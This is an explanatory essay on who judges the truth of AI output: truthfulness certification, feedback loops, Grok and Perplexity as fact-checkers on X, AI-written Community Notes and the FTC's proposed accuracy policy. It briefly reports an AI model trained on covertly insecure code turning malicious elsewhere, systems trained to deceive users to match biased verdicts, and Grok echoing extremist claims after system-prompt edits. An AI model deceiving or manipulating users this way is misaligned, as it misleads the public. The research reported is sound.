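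But Mill was mainly concerned with listeners. He describes silencing an opinion as robbing the human race, including people not yet born, and the loss is the same whether the silenced speaker is a person or a program. How much listeners lose depends on where they get their information. If one person in a hundred asks chatbots about medicine, the other 99 can still come across Marshall's work. If nearly everyone asks chatbots, and every certified chatbot gives the same answer, his freedom to publish is worth much less. Evans and colleagues expect AI to produce a growing share of meaningful communication, perhaps eventually most of it.

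A truthfulness standard can also leave more room for dissent than a ban on opinions. In 1983, a chatbot that said "bacteria cause most ulcers" would have failed the standard, but it could have truthfully said "Two researchers in Perth think that bacteria cause most ulcers, and here is their evidence," whatever the cause turned out to be. A certified chatbot could therefore have given people the dissenting view that Mill wanted them to hear. Developers might still have kept it from doing so, because the safest way to pass a test is to avoid the subject. A captured verifier could also call the report misleading for giving a fringe theory too much attention.

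Mill's argument also depends on false opinions meeting true ones in public, where people can compare them. Chatbots can undermine this condition, because critics cannot answer falsehoods told in private. Some restriction on machine falsehoods may therefore help the kind of discussion Mill wanted. His argument is strongest against rules that keep chatbots from presenting a serious minority view, and it hardly applies to a rule against inventing a customer's bank balance.

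Evans and colleagues fear that standards meant for machines will also end up limiting what people say. People who learn from chatbots will tend to repeat what chatbots are allowed to say. If Marshall had used an AI assistant to draft his papers, and it had refused to write the sentence about bacteria, a rule for machines would have restricted a human author. And once a government has an office that can judge millions of machine statements cheaply, it could apply the same software to what people post, and officials could say that the public already trusts it.

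### Evidence of feedback between models and people

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models learn beliefs from human text, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what those users write. They expected this feedback loop to reduce the diversity of ideas and possibly to lock in false ones. They built a formal model of the loop, simulated it with language models, and examined records of real conversations with GPT models. In those conversations, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower.

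The result is consistent with the hypothesis, but it is far from showing that false beliefs have become locked in. A new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring different tasks, and either could reduce diversity. Diversity also falls when people all learn something true. The study concerned ordinary chatbots without a common verifier. If several developers trained on the same verdicts, the effect would presumably be stronger, because a user who switched chatbots would get the same answer.

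There is experimental evidence for one part of the loop. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. The answers leaned slightly towards sad. An algorithm trained on those answers was more biased towards sad, and new participants who saw its judgments shifted their own answers the same way. The effect was weaker when people saw judgments from other people. Judging faces at a glance is very different from forming a belief about medicine, and participants had no reason to dispute the judgments they saw. Still, a small bias grew after passing through an algorithm once, without anyone trying to persuade the participants.

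### The "Ministry of Truth" objection

When *Truthful AI* appeared in 2021, several readers thought it might make matters worse. One of them, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, imagined what would happen if politicians and chief executives acted on it. Without standards, companies might train AI systems to attract clicks, and the systems would talk so much nonsense that people would learn not to trust them. With standards, governments might set up prestigious "Ministries of Truth", and companies would train their systems to follow the party line. Wherever that line was obviously false, a system would have to learn either to believe it or to deceive people. The public would trust such a system more because a ministry had certified it.

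On this view, a less accurate system can do less damage if readers trust it less. Suppose an uncertified chatbot gives 90 false answers in 1,000 and a certified one gives 20. If readers act on a tenth of the uncertified chatbot's answers and all of the certified one's, they act on nine false answers from the first and 20 from the second. But distrusting the uncertified chatbot also makes them miss more than 800 true answers, so the objection is strongest where one false belief can do more harm than many true ones do good.

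Another commenter argued that the regulator would really enforce agreement with what most people accept. In the commenter's example, a sixteenth-century society that used the paper's methods would get an AI system that told people to treat fevers with leeches.

Others doubted that anyone knows how to prevent capture. Evans and colleagues had suggested decentralised evaluators, modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software or prediction markets. A critic replied that software and markets do well where results can be checked quickly, as when code is run, but that no market can settle why two social groups have unequal outcomes. Another reader thought that almost every existing evaluation body was captured to some degree, and that the most influential ones were at greatest risk.

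The same critic also questioned whether the damage would stay within politics. A system trained to match biased verdicts may no longer be *trying* to tell the truth about anything. It might pursue the bias elsewhere, for instance by slanting answers about particular people, or it might reach the required verdicts through strange reasoning that has unpredictable effects on other subjects.

Later experiments suggest that this is possible. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues, including Evans, reported that a language model they trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. So it may matter whether a system learns a false verdict as an honest mistake or as something it should say despite the evidence,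 though training on insecure code is only a rough guide to training on false verdicts.

### Replies to the objection

In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question session with their co-authors, Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021) discussed the worry about misplaced trust and doubted that people would learn to distrust AI systems if nobody certified them. They argued that companies have reasons to make these systems accurate on ordinary subjects, since systems that constantly say absurd things are not very useful. Readers will then trust them on other subjects too. Readers can also mistake fluent, witty text for expertise. Human charlatans keep devoted followers without any certificate, and an AI charlatan could try far more approaches to find what works.

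One author was also sceptical of arguments for leaving a problem alone because people might become complacent once somebody fixed it. The same author expected repeated AI deception to lead to some kind of regulation, whether or not anyone had thought about it carefully. The reader who had asked the question largely accepted this, and thought regulation inspired by the paper would plausibly be better than the default, though mostly not very different.

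The reply has been the stronger side of this exchange so far, since Google's AI Overviews have no certificate and most of their readers never click on a source. But it shows only that people already believe uncertified falsehoods. A certificate could still add to that trust, and it would be odd to want certificates if they added none.

In *All of Owain_Evans's Comments + Replies*, Evans answered that capture is a matter of degree. One can ask what share of a verifier's answers are wrong because of bias, and compare that share with the alternatives. He expects people to ask mostly about things that have little to do with politics, such as chemistry, computer code, or whether they are likely to regret renting a particular apartment. A verifier would have to be extremely biased to get those questions wrong.

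Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are politically charged, and a captured verifier gives the wrong verdict on half of them, producing ten false answers. If chatbots would otherwise get nine percent of the remaining 980 wrong, and the verifier catches eight in nine of those errors, about ten more remain. By this count, even a captured verifier is well worth having, because the reader accepts about 20 falsehoods instead of 90.

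The count gives every falsehood the same weight, but the ten political ones all favour the same party, and every reader sees them, perhaps just before an election. The mistakes about apartments favour no particular side, and each affects only one tenant. Evans's measure is still useful because it would show whether a verifier's errors favour one side. To calculate it, someone would have to judge the verifier's answers, and on contested subjects that judge must not share the verifier's bias.

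Evans also pointed out that users can ask a chatbot whether a subject is controversial, what might be biasing its answer, and what the best opposing argument is. He conceded that some people won't ask, that chatbots may not be good enough to answer, and that the same political bias may affect their answers.

He also suggested making standards optional and letting people choose among competing evaluation bodies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written a story about an internet divided between rival systems of censorship and propaganda, replied that individual choice would be enough to produce that division. Each major ideology would have its own set of services. Nobody would build one for every combination of views, so most people would have to accept some propaganda they disagreed with. That would still be better than one compulsory verifier, since people could at least see that the verifiers disagreed.

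The leech example is harder to answer, because a society cannot certify systems using knowledge it doesn't have. But an uncertified system trained on sixteenth-century books would recommend leeches too. Certification could, however, remove the rare system that disagrees. That system would pass the test for negligent falsehoods only if the evaluators could follow its evidence or if it expressed its view cautiously. Evans and colleagues say that their rules should aim to prevent egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to conform. But most sixteenth-century physicians would have considered "leeches do not cure fevers" an egregious untruth.

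Without an outside verifier, developers still judge what counts as a good answer about ulcers or minimum wages, because they have to reward some answers and discourage others during training. Outsiders usually can't see those judgments or appeal against them, and the company may profit from particular answers. An outside verifier that published its reasons would improve on this. But a developer's mistakes affect only its own products, and competitors are free to give different answers. A verifier that every developer has to satisfy would remove that freedom, even if its verdicts were more accurate than any company's.

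## Chatbots as fact-checkers on social media

So far, no country has a verifier that every AI developer must satisfy. But users of X, formerly Twitter, already use two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, as verifiers by asking them in public whether other people's posts are true. Here AI systems are judging people's claims, rather than the other way around. Each verdict is also a new AI claim, and usually nobody checks it.

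### From paid fact-checkers to "@grok is this true?"

From 2016, Meta paid outside organisations to check posts on Facebook and later on Instagram. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would stop doing so in the United States (LSE USAPP blog, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created.

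Two months later, X let users call on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in any conversation. A user replies to a post, tags @grok and asks whether it is true, and the answer appears publicly underneath. Perplexity ran a similar account. By June, The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) described people who had asked chatbots about rumours during India's four-day conflict with Pakistan and received more falsehoods.

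In the largest study of the practice, *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Most concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and with crowds of ordinary people had found the same difference in accuracy.

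One attraction of chatbots as fact-checkers is speed. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and the median answer took 59 seconds. Grok will also confirm that a post is true, which professional fact-checkers seldom do. Of the posts it rated simply true or false, it called 51.4 percent true. In a collection of about 116,000 verdicts by 39 professional organisations, only 8 percent were "true", because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look false. Someone who doubts an accurate post will therefore often find no professional check of it.

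### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings with each other and with those of human fact-checkers. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts both had rated. For 13.6 percent, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third, presumably with one giving a clear verdict and the other an intermediate one.

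On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5 percent of the time, and Perplexity's did 57.7 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0 percent of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API, which lets other programs use the model, did better than the bot on X. Their rate of agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves, but with only 100 posts, a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Still, part of the bot's poor result seems to come from how xAI set it up on X rather than from the limits of the company's models.

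According to Wack and Warren, a September 2026 revision of the paper counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts, each rated by three hired fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. On these figures, Grok-3 looks nearly interchangeable with a professional, partly because the professionals agreed with each other less than in the earlier version.

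The 54.5 percent figure measures agreement, not accuracy, so it does not mean that Grok is right about half the time. Suppose that every claim is either true or false and that each fact-checker judges 80 percent of claims correctly, with independent mistakes. Two fact-checkers then agree on 68 percent of claims, because they are both right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. The next table compares some imaginary chatbots with one of these fact-checkers.

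| Chatbot | Correct verdicts | Agreement with the fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the fact-checker | 80% | 100% |
| Right 60 percent of the time, independently | 60% | 56% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

The chatbot that copies the fact-checker gets the best score even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong, while the chatbot that is always right loses a fifth of its score because the fact-checker makes mistakes. Real ratings have more than two categories, so one cannot calculate Grok's true accuracy from the 54.5 percent figure.

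Chatbots could plausibly be copying fact-checkers. Deepfake Watch's *Grok Your Facts?* reported early on that many of the bots' answers cited fact-checking outlets such as BOOM in India. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Grok replies during the 2026 war with Iran that cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. An answer based on a good fact-check is useful, but its agreement with fact-checkers is then hardly independent evidence that it is correct. Chatbots that rely on fact-checkers also lose some of their sources when those organisations lose funding.

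Two chatbots can also make the same mistake. In June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that six of 11 leading chatbots repeated the claim as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both rated it true, so a user who asked one to check the other would have seen the false claim confirmed.

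Agreement rates also depend on which claims are included. When Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of posts that Grok had rated, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. Both figures are far above the 52.6 percent in the earlier study, but they exclude Grok's mixed verdicts and the claims that Perplexity could not resolve.

### Fresh news and old falsehoods

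Chatbots seem to be worst at checking breaking news, which is what people on X most want checked. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok. The same month, California's governor posted photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles. The photographs were real, but Grok told users that they probably came from Afghanistan, which gave people a reason to reject something true (Al Jazeera, *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*).

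Newer models still have this problem. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reported similar failures in March 2026. Since February 2026, the British charity Full Fact has asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about a claim just before publishing its own fact-check of it. This is a hard test, because the chatbots can't yet read Full Fact's answer. Full Fact found multiple errors, including chatbots wrongly identifying pictures as taken in Iran or Israel.

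Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR published in late August, so many had been around for months. By then, someone had usually written a refutation that a chatbot could find. The two kinds of result are reasonably consistent if chatbots are good at finding an existing debunking and much less reliable when they have to work out the answer themselves.

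### What the answers do to beliefs

In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but naming Perplexity had no such effect.

An older experiment was less encouraging. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. The chatbot recognised most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that the chatbot had mislabelled as false, and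 more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about. The model is long out of date, but the finding about readers may still hold, and it suggests that a persuasive fact-checker spreads its mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

Users can't easily tell which they are getting. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers linked to or named a source. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Al Jazeera that he trains people to leave a post and look for reliable sources elsewhere, but that he sees them doing the opposite with Grok.

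### Grok beside Community Notes

X already had a fact-checking system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and reaching that agreement takes time. Wack and Warren's final sample contained 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok about. Only 968 of them (about 3%) had a visible note, and the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

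X's rules also prevent it from showing notes that confirm a post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts, and raters marked them helpful in 60.6 percent of ratings, compared with 50.0 percent for notes that called posts misleading. Ordinary readers saw none of the confirming notes beneath the posts. Of the two systems, only Grok will confirm a true claim to a reader who doubts it.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) linked 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X to Community Notes. For 85.7 percent of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had called on Grok before the note became visible. But posts with more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a helpful note, after allowing for factors such as replies and reposts. On individual posts, the two systems seemed to have little influence on each other.

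Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes across the platform. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about online deception, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project participation in the three months after. Requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection, but a projection from three months of data can't rule out other causes. Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes but don't claim that Grok caused it.

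If people are moving to Grok, they are giving up some protection against error. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of those notes may be wrong, but each had to convince people with different politics, while Grok's answers appear without anyone's approval.

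### An AI that writes notes

X has also let outside developers submit AI-written notes since September 2025, and human raters decide whether to show them. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a system that writes such notes and ran it from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026.

When enough users had flagged a post, a version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then decided whether the post needed a note. It declined 29.0 percent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9 percent for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and software checked the links, the length and whether the wording was too opinionated. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts.

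| | AI writer | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that qualified for display | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with a final status of "not helpful" | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score from raters who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Critical ratings with the tag "note not needed" | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critical ratings with the tag "incorrect" | 24.0% | 22.6% |

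X showed fewer of the AI notes than of the human ones, but the comparison is unfair because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post. Its notes therefore tended to arrive later and receive fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. More of them would also have qualified for display, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

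Li and Bakker's main analysis uses individual ratings, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. They estimated the AI notes' advantage as

0.104 − 0.087r − 0.190r²

where r is the rater's position, negative for the left and positive for the right. A rater in the centre gave AI notes about 0.10 more than human ones. At r = −0.4 the advantage was 0.11, and at r = 0.4 it was only 0.04. Beyond about 0.55 on the right, the equation predicts that raters prefer the human notes. The AI notes were thus popular with a wide range of people, though less so with the right.

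The tags give some idea of why. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and unbiased language, and less often called them argumentative. They were about equally likely to call the two kinds of note incorrect. The AI's advantage therefore seems to be in tone and sourcing. The test can't establish that its notes were more accurate, because nobody checked them against the facts. The AI's most distinctive fault was correcting jokes, satire and personal opinions as if they were factual claims.

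AI writers already produce a large part of Community Notes. A Tow Center analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day, and that X cannot see how developers build their bots. Indicator put the AI share of helpful notes at about 18 percent in early January 2026. By May, according to the headline of a later Indicator article that Li and Bakker cite, eight bots were writing half of all notes. Grok and Community Notes also overlap. Li and Bakker's AI writer relied on Grok for its research, and 2.6 percent of the human notes in their sample cited Grok. If Grok gets a story wrong, the error can now also reach readers through a note.

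### Who writes Grok's instructions

Human raters can reject a bad note, but xAI alone decides how Grok answers. Like other chatbots, Grok receives written instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. xAI can change Grok's answers to everyone by editing a few lines of this prompt, and several such edits became public in 2025.

In February, users found instructions for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval and that the company had reversed it.

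In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". The company said somebody had instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject, in breach of its policies. Musk had promoted the claim that South African leaders were encouraging genocide of white people. xAI promised tighter review and began to publish Grok's instructions.

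In July, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in public replies. xAI removed the line and apologised. It attributed the replies to a code update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok too likely to echo users' extremist posts.

Even if xAI's explanations are accurate, one employee was able to change what a widely used fact-checker told people about the company's owner. The February instruction is a small example of capture, whoever ordered it, because it protected two powerful men from one kind of unwelcome verdict. To get the same protection under Meta's old programme, someone would have had to influence many separate organisations.

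Publishing the instructions let outsiders see the new line in July, but they still can't see how xAI trains the model or which sources it favours. After Grok cited Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog that Musk has sued, he wrote, "Shame on you, Grok", and called its sourcing terrible, according to Arab News. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) points out that a developer can give a chatbot a political slant just by choosing what its answers emphasise.

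There is some evidence that Grok has not simply adopted its owner's opinions. PsyPost describes a preprint in which Grok took much the same positions on ten polarising statements as GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. But ten statements is a small sample, and a test of general opinions would probably have missed the February instruction, which mattered only when someone asked who spreads misinformation.

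### Are these chatbots arbiters of truth?

Chatbots have not yet become arbiters of truth on social media, mainly because people remain free to ignore them and often do. Users made over a million requests in eight months, but a typical answer has a tiny audience. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply appeared on a screen 44 times and received no likes or reposts. They also report that 76.8 percent of users asked Grok something only once, though this probably understates repeat use, because they collected a sample of Grok's replies and somebody who asked ten times might appear in it once.

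Not everyone who asks a chatbot to check a post intends to accept the answer. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify the requests, and it labelled 24.4 percent as rhetorical or not questions at all. Some users tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post, and others do it to avoid being attacked themselves. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) presents evidence that correcting someone by calling on Grok draws less personal abuse than confronting them directly. That gives Grok a kind of authority in arguments, but the partisan split over its verdicts limits that authority, since a Democrat who distrusts Grok can ask Perplexity, read a newspaper or believe the original post.

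Chatbots come closest to being arbiters when they make a mistake, because their errors are hard to correct. Professional fact-checkers normally have an editor to write to and a way of publishing corrections, but Grok has no comparable procedure. Full Fact got no response from X about the errors it had found. Community Notes offer little remedy, because Grok's answers are replies and volunteers rarely write notes on replies. Of the 5,384 replies in Wack and Warren's data, one had a visible note. Users can challenge Grok in the same thread, and it may well change its answer, but anyone who read the first answer and moved on will probably never see the second.

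## Governments as judges of accuracy

A company has to respond to a regulator that accuses it of breaking the law, whereas people on X can ignore Grok's verdicts. Since 2025 the US government has used its powers to influence how accurate AI systems are, first by setting conditions for the systems it buys and then by proposing to treat some departures from accuracy as consumer deception.

### Two orders on truthful AI

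On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". ("Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on matters such as race and gender.) According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". One of Trump's examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its images.

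Under the order, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily find out about them. Vendors can partly satisfy this by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

A company that disliked these terms could still sell to everyone except the government. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, was aimed at the whole market, particularly state AI laws. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Trump singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, saying it could "force AI models to produce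 false results".

The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months, Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. By then, Colorado had replaced the law. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a proposed statement on 1 July 2026. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, points out that the commission no longer has members from the opposing party who could criticise or vouch for its decisions.

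### What the FTC proposed

In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC applies an old law to AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC's argument has four steps:

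1. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect the systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers.
3. A company misleads these consumers if it steers its system toward some other goal that they did not ask for, would not expect and do not know about.
4. The company's reason for doing this is no defence, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.

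Suppose a company secretly trains its chatbot to say that women signed the US Constitution, when all 39 signers were men. The FTC could argue that users asked a factual question and got an answer designed to serve a purpose the company hadn't disclosed. This case is close to one of the FTC's own examples, in which a developer distorts factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

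The company could avoid liability without changing the answers by telling users what it was doing. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence buried in the terms of service or a single notice contradicted by later advertising would not be enough. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter think it is unclear whether it would be enough for a company to say that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination.

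Companies would not have to test their systems, obtain a certificate or reach any particular level of accuracy. The FTC says that hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, do not break the law by themselves, though a company could break it by misrepresenting how often they occur. The FTC would penalise a hidden intention, which is almost the reverse of Evans and colleagues' proposal to penalise negligence. The AI Overview that called a Munich publisher a scam would probably not break the law under the FTC's approach, because nobody at Google seems to have intended that claim.

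The FTC has not adopted the statement, as far as anyone has reported. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*, written after public comments closed on 31 July, reported that the agency had not said when it might issue a final version. Even if adopted, the statement would not be law. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, an article by the law firm BCLP, calls a policy statement the FTC's least binding tool. The agency uses such statements to tell companies how it interprets Section 5, but a court could interpret that section differently.

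### The FTC's case

The FTC (2026) presents this as ordinary consumer protection. In its announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Users cannot see how a company trains its model, so they are unlikely to notice a hidden purpose. If the company has to reveal that purpose, users can decide whether they still want the product.

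Much of this is conventional law. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, calls it well settled that a company's motive does not matter in a deception case, whether it steered people in a misleading way for political reasons or to protect its reputation. He also finds the FTC's treatment of disclosure consistent with its earlier policy and with court decisions about fine print.

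According to CyberScoop, the America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". The foundation claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to prioritize liberal values and treat them as neutral.

A developer could hide a conservative aim as easily as a liberal one, and the legal argument covers both, as well as aims that have nothing to do with politics. Moriarty suggests that users might reasonably expect a chatbot's shopping advice to serve their interests rather than those of its advertisers. By the FTC's reasoning, a company would also be deceiving its users if its chatbot secretly favoured paying advertisers.

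### Colorado's law

Colorado's original law, from May 2024, imposed broad duties on AI companies to prevent discrimination, including some kinds of disparate impact. A system has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a group, such as older people or members of one race, even though its rules do not mention the group. The legislature repealed and replaced the law in May 2026. According to Moriarty, the new version makes existing federal and state civil rights laws the standard for bias. The FTC still objects because AI companies might be liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. It fears that they will alter their systems' outputs to reduce this risk.

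An invented example shows when such an alteration would make a system less accurate. A landlord uses an AI tool to estimate which applicants will fail to pay rent. Its developer trained it on past eviction cases from two neighbourhoods, with 100 tenants in each:

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who missed rent | 10 | 10 |
| Tenants whom landlords tried to evict for it | 10 | 5 |
| Risk according to the tool | 10% | 5% |
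| Risk after the developer adjusts the tool | 10% | 10% |

The adjusted tool matches the eviction records less well than the original. But the landlord asked about missed rent, and the adjusted tool is more accurate about that because landlords in the West were more lenient. If only five tenants in the West had missed rent, the same adjustment would have made the tool less accurate, and a landlord who was not told about it would have a fair complaint. The FTC would therefore have to look at what the user had asked for and how well the original data measured it, not just whether the developer had adjusted the output.

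Trump's order had called for an argument that federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws of this kind. The FTC admits that the FTC Act has no clause that does so, but argues that a state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Moriarty finds this argument weak. A company could have obeyed both the original Colorado law and the FTC Act by disclosing its adjustments, so the remaining argument is that the state law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law. Courts have narrowed this doctrine, and Ferguson himself called it "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

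In a letter led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), twenty-one attorneys general replied that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law. Congress has had opportunities to do so, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill.

### Objections to the theory

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, disputes the FTC's account of what consumers expect. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law and not to discriminate, so a company that adjusts its system to comply with a civil rights law is doing what consumers expect and has nothing to disclose.

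EPIC cites a poll by a civil rights coalition in which 75 percent of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. But people can support such a rule without knowing how current systems work, so the poll is weak evidence of what they expect. EPIC's argument is stronger for hiring and housing, where discrimination laws are decades old, than for a chatbot that answers questions about history.

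EPIC also argues that discrimination by an algorithm can itself be an unfair practice under Section 5. The FTC has taken this view in the past. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of harming customers, especially women and people of colour, with a facial recognition system whose accuracy the company had not tested. In that case, preventing discrimination and improving accuracy would have required much the same work.

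The attorneys general reject the FTC's assumption that AI output is neutral until somebody interferes. Developers choose the training data, reward some answers and discourage others, and keep making changes after release. The FTC accepts that a system must balance accuracy against goals such as clarity and brevity. Companies also stop their models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, whatever the user's stated objective. In their letter, the attorneys general call such changes deliberate manipulations that protect the public, and they see no loss of accuracy in them.

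They are right that no untouched version of a chatbot exists to serve as the standard. Before a developer trains it to answer questions, a language model mostly continues text in the style of its training data, including the mistakes. But the FTC doesn't strictly need a neutral system, because a company can mislead people about a product that was never neutral. The FTC could compare what the company told customers with what it did.

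The attorneys general also warn against exempting hallucinations so broadly. If developers learn to prevent most hallucinations, a company might still allow them to save money or make its chatbot more entertaining. Those falsehoods would come from a design decision, and Evans and colleagues' test for negligence would cover them.

Moriarty's main legal objection is that the FTC relies heavily on things companies never said. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their operators, the FTC's staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was safe. The commissioners refused to call the maker's silence deceptive, because that would expand the idea of deception "virtually without limits". They instead ruled the practice unfair, which required evidence of injury. The new statement involves no such evidence. It depends on the view that a company that promotes a chatbot as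 a tool for solving problems is promising that the chatbot has no hidden ideology.

### Who would determine the accurate answer?

Several groups see the FTC's AI policy proposal as a threat to free speech. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly. He explains that the FTC's legal analysis concerns what companies say about their models and does not directly cover the models' output, so the FTC would have no case against a company that openly sold a left-wing or right-wing chatbot.

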